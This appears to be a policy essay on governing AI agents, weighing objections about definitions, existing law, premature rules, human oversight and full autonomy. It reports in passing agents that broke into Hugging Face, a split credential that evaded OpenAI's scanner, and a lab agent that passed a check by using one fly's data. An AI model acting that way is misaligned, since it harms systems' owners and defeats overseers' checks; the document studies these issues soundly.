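The need for coordination explains much of this pattern. An organisation can limit its own agents, log their actions and switch them off by itself, but rollbacks between companies, agent channels and commitment devices need at least one other party to cooperate. NIST's decision to begin with agents inside organisations also fits, because an organisation can give its own agents IDs without asking every website to recognise them.

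Governments can provide the coordination themselves if they decide a measure is worth the effort, as they did with incident reporting and China's standard. A legal deadline applies whether or not companies agree to report, and a national standard gives them a common system to adopt.

Some proposals have little official support because they are immature. Sandbox economies and the more ambitious commitment devices are still mostly untried, so officials would have little experience on which to base a rule. This does not explain why rollbacks have so little support, since banks have reversed payments for decades. Officials also do not wait for strong evidence before they recommend something. Singapore's framework recommended human approval months before Anthropic published its experiment on how often people miss dangerous commands.

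Cost does not seem to determine what officials recommend. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, despite the extra running cost. Companies that follow such advice pay most of the cost, and the government spends little. Cost may matter more when governments consider making these measures binding, because companies would then have a stronger reason to object.

It also matters which agencies wrote the texts. Much of the advice comes from cybersecurity bodies, which helps explain why access controls and logs appear so often. A payments or consumer regulator would be better suited to write rules on rollbacks, and a competition authority could deal with pricing agents. A sandbox economy might involve all of them, and each could leave the work to the others. The effect of who wrote the texts is hard to separate from the need for coordination, because a measure that involves several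 kinds of company often involves several regulators too.

Some proposals may be too new to have been taken up. Chan and colleagues assessed agent identifiers in January 2024, but their paper on rollbacks, agent channels and commitment devices came a year later, and the proposal for sandbox economies came later still. NIST was still collecting comments for its identity project nine months after the concept paper, even though the project deals with familiar security standards. A proposal from 2025 with no agency responsible for it had little chance of becoming a rule by the end of 2026.

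## Objections to governing agents as a separate category

Some critics don't see the slow official adoption of these proposals as a failure. Some doubt that agents need rules of their own, or think it is too early to write them. Others say the proposals depend on human supervision that people can't provide, or ask too little of the companies that build agents.

### An unclear category

A law about agents has to define which systems it covers. Bent argued in 2025 that the term "agent" had become too diluted to be useful, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* draws on that paper to warn that a poor definition could lead policymakers to adopt the wrong rules. Singapore's framework offers a working definition but notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Because agency is a matter of degree, any cut-off produces odd results. Depending on which existing definition it used, a law could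 cover a few dozen products or almost any chatbot with a tool.

One answer is to grade systems instead of dividing them into agents and everything else. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels, based on how much of a program the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
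| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to carry out a step, including which tool to use | What the steps are |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Nothing |

The scale measures how a program works, not how much damage it can do. A program that writes and runs code in a sealed environment would rank above a multi-step agent with access to a company's bank account. Coding agents are also hard to place. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which would put it at the top level, but elsewhere in the paper Mitchell and colleagues reserve that level for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code's permission checks are such constraints, so its level might depend on whether the user has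 switched them off.

Regulators could write rules for particular actions instead of for agents as a category. *The Interposition Problem*, posted on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, sorts actions into those people can delegate to an agent and those they should keep for themselves. A rule about large payments would apply whatever the seller called its product, just as the EU's AI Act applies to any AI hiring software.

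Rules about single actions miss harm that builds up over many actions, such as price collusion or the split credential that got past OpenAI's scanner. A separate category is most useful in cases like these, where the danger comes from a system planning many steps by itself.

The vagueness also matters less for advice than for law. Shavit and colleagues say that many or all of their practices would make sense under other definitions of an agent. A company can keep logs without deciding whether its product qualifies as an agent, but a company that faces fines needs to know whether it does. The reviewers compare the confusion over agents to that over privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove called "a concept in disarray". Many countries have passed privacy laws anyway, often by regulating something narrower and easier to recognise, such as the handling of personal data.

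### Existing law and ordinary engineering

Some legal scholars think agents raise familiar problems that courts and engineers can already handle. Desai and Riedl (2026) respond in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* to colleagues who want regulation before agents cause havoc. One of those colleagues, Jonathan Zittrain, has warned that an agent asked to order from Domino's might buy a thousand pizzas.

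Desai and Riedl reply that an agent usually has to go through an application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests an online service accepts. A pizza company could set its API to refuse any order above 20 pizzas. They consider this control arguably stronger than the law's control over human agents. A human agent can break a rule and face the consequences later, whereas software can't place an order the API won't accept.

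Existing law has also covered some mistakes by AI systems. Air Canada's customer-service software quoted a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable without needing a law about AI.

Desai and Riedl do want developers to train AI agents to meet two duties that human agents have, which are to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They find nothing equivalent in computer science's idea of an agent. A loyal travel agent, human or AI, would not book a worse hotel to earn a commission.

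The argument about APIs is weaker when an agent doesn't use one. Perplexity's Assistant shops through the customer's own browser, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in. A court applying existing law can also decide a case on facts that have little to do with whether an agent is safe or honest. The appeals court's ruling on the Assistant, for example, depended on whose computer had contacted Amazon's.

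In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare for AI risks mainly through resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligent AI would make things worse. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their view covers every kind of AI, so it gives agents no special status.

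Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* One of their examples is software that finds security flaws automatically. For years, anyone has been able to download such tools for free and search on a scale no person could match. The tools ended up improving security because defenders had the same ones as attackers and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down large shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

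Three proposed signs that a government measure is extraordinary are that it restricts activity because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Most proposals for agents do not fit this description well. A law requiring deployers to keep logs, for example, would burden the companies that run the agents and would go through a legislature. Identity checks on every customer who rents computing power come closer, because most of those customers have done nothing wrong.

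The "normal technology" view is a better argument against emergency powers than against rules for agents. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing requirements among the measures that both sides of their debate support, and Kapoor co-wrote the proposal for agent advocates, which calls for regulating platforms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI is already causing.

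Even regulators who rely on existing law may need new ways to enforce it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers designed their current tools around systems that make predictions, such as those used in hiring and lending. Activity logs and identifiers could supply some of the tools needed for agents. A right to compensation is of little use to victims who don't know who is responsible. Air Canada's passenger knew which company to blame, but Hugging Face at first did not.

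### Rules that come too early

The case for waiting is that a law would make today's practices mandatory before people know which of them work. If a 2025 law had required a person to approve every change an agent makes, it would have mandated a check that failed to stop most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment a year later.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer the older example of US export restrictions on encryption software. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. People may lose years of benefits before a government undoes a bad rule.

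Waiting to regulate can also lock in immature standards. Companies adopt protocols without being legally required to, and a widely used protocol is hard to replace, as the internet's routing system shows. The choice is then between a standard that public bodies help shape and one that the largest companies settle among themselves.

*Radical Optionality* makes a similar point about advanced AI in general, arguing that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks. LawAI, a legal think tank, adds that governments need years to build institutions that could govern very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists. Neither argument shows which rules for agents to adopt now.

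The risk of acting early depends on what a rule specifies. A law requiring every agent to carry an identifier in a particular format could soon be out of date, but a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days would still work whichever protocol became popular. The reports would also provide some of the evidence that supporters of waiting say is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy.

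Voluntary guidance carries less risk still. Singapore revised its framework after four months, which few legislatures could do with a statute.

### Supervision that people can't provide

Many official frameworks assume that a person can supervise an agent. Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective supervision is currently infeasible. One reason is what he calls the goal-plan-execution gap. The user supplies a goal, the agent turns it into a plan and acts on it, and something can go wrong at each stage without the user seeing it.

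*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports an example from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

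That kind of examination takes time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour just to read them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and so is least prepared in the rare emergency when the machine needs help. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same argument about AI laws and company policies. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues that regulations assume people can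 oversee AI but give them no way to learn how.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that produce smooth summaries and discourage questions. The paper presents this as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

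The evidence for the argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people miss dangerous actions, and miss more as a session goes on. It provides much less evidence on whether their skills decline over months. On skill decline, the 2026 paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The fruit-fly case comes from one laboratory that was deliberately looking for such mistakes.

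One of the three objections to their view that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and that people seldom study them closely. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This research slightly weakens the case for Anthropic's Plan Mode, since a user can read a plan carefully and still not know whether the agent will follow it.

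The remaining objection is that better-trained agents will make supervision unnecessary. The 2026 paper argues that nobody has shown that training can eliminate the need for oversight, and that people will still want different things from the same agent.

None of these critics wants to abandon human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose more than a dozen ways to improve it:

- Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation.
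- Employers could plant known errors in an agent's work and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.
- Staff could regularly do the task without AI, to keep their skills.
- Companies could stop people who benefit from an agent's output from being the ones who approve it.

The paper acknowledges that employers could also use records of the errors reviewers miss to monitor staff, and that these records could end up in performance reviews. Users may dislike the extra effort. These measures suit a hospital or a bank better than someone using an agent to book a holiday.

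Frameworks can still rely on people to make rare, high-stakes decisions and to set an agent's limits before it starts, but not to catch errors throughout a long, fast task.

### The case against full autonomy

Other critics think the proposals accept too much autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They examine how giving up control to agents affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They find that greater autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, and that it can bring both benefits and risks for some other values, such as efficiency. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

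Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and realised there was no attack. The example shows why someone might want a person between a computer and a nuclear weapon, but it helps less in deciding whether an agent should be free to rewrite a spreadsheet.

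"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) is an ethical analysis of existing research and product descriptions, so it does not measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. It reports arguments for full autonomy, such as the hope that artificial general intelligence could help solve climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over a system that capable.

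Shavit and colleagues make a more modest case for agents. An agent that can search the web and revise its own queries may give more accurate answers. One that compiles scan reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions could let a radiologist see more people. They do not claim that these benefits outweigh the risks. Most of the benefits require only a multi-step agent, which Mitchell and colleagues would allow under human control, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

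The attack on Hugging Face supports the worry about control but also shows a problem with enforcing the proposed ban on full autonomy. A developer can intend to build a semi-autonomous agent and discover later that its constraints do not hold. A regulator would need a reliable test of those constraints, which OpenAI's white paper left as an open question.

Two of Mitchell's arguments are also in tension. In 2025 she and her colleagues favoured semi-autonomous agents because people keep some control over them. In 2026 she, Ghosh and Passi argued that supervising agents weakens people's judgment. If so, that control is worth less than it appears, which could justify tighter limits on what agents may do or more investment in the people who supervise them.

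### Duties that developers wrote for others

Mitchell and colleagues write in a 2026 paper that responsibility for oversight now falls almost entirely on users. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any time. Passi and Singh quote this assurance and reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Such users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

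This criticism fits OpenAI's announcement better than its white paper. Shavit and colleagues gave duties to developers and deployers as well as users, and wrote that AI developers could not and should not settle such questions alone. The paper's weakness is that it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among these parties, so companies can decide this in their own terms of service, as Best Buy did to its customers' disadvantage.

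Anthropic's auto mode took over routine checks from users, which is evidence against the claim that developers only shift duties onto users. But a developer can take over checks without agreeing to pay for the damage when a check fails.

The critics also have interests. Mitchell and Ghosh work for Hugging Face, which promotes open models as an alternative to the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But a ban on full autonomy would restrict many of Hugging Face's own users, so the argument does not simply serve the company.

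Passi and Singh would give organisations that deploy agents a right to see incident records, and have them assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to intervene. A consumer has no employer to provide any of this, so protection would have to come from the developer, the seller or the law.

### What evidence could settle

The dispute over human oversight is the easiest to test. A company could plant harmless errors in agents' work for a year and compare staff who only supervise with staff who also do the task every week. If both groups kept catching the same number of errors all year, the claim that supervision erodes skill would look much weaker.

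Evidence could also show whether existing law is enough. Researchers would need to know how often people harmed by agents could identify who was responsible and recover their losses. Few records of this exist, which gives both supporters and opponents of a separate category a reason to support incident reporting. To test whether a draft definition is too vague, several regulators could apply it to the same 50 products. If they disagreed about many of the products, the definition would not be ready for use in a law.

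Whether rules are premature depends partly on how quickly good practice changes, which researchers can measure. It also depends on a value judgment about how a society should weigh a year of unnecessary restrictions against a year of preventable harm. The charge of self-interest also involves both facts and values. Researchers can use contracts and court records to find out who pays when an agent makes a mistake, but people who agree on those facts can still disagree about who ought to pay.

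Whether to allow full autonomy depends most on values. Tests could measure how often agents break out of their limits, and might one day show that an agent makes fewer mistakes than its human supervisors. Someone who cares only about results might then let it work alone. Mitchell and colleagues would not, because they hold that people should always keep some control.
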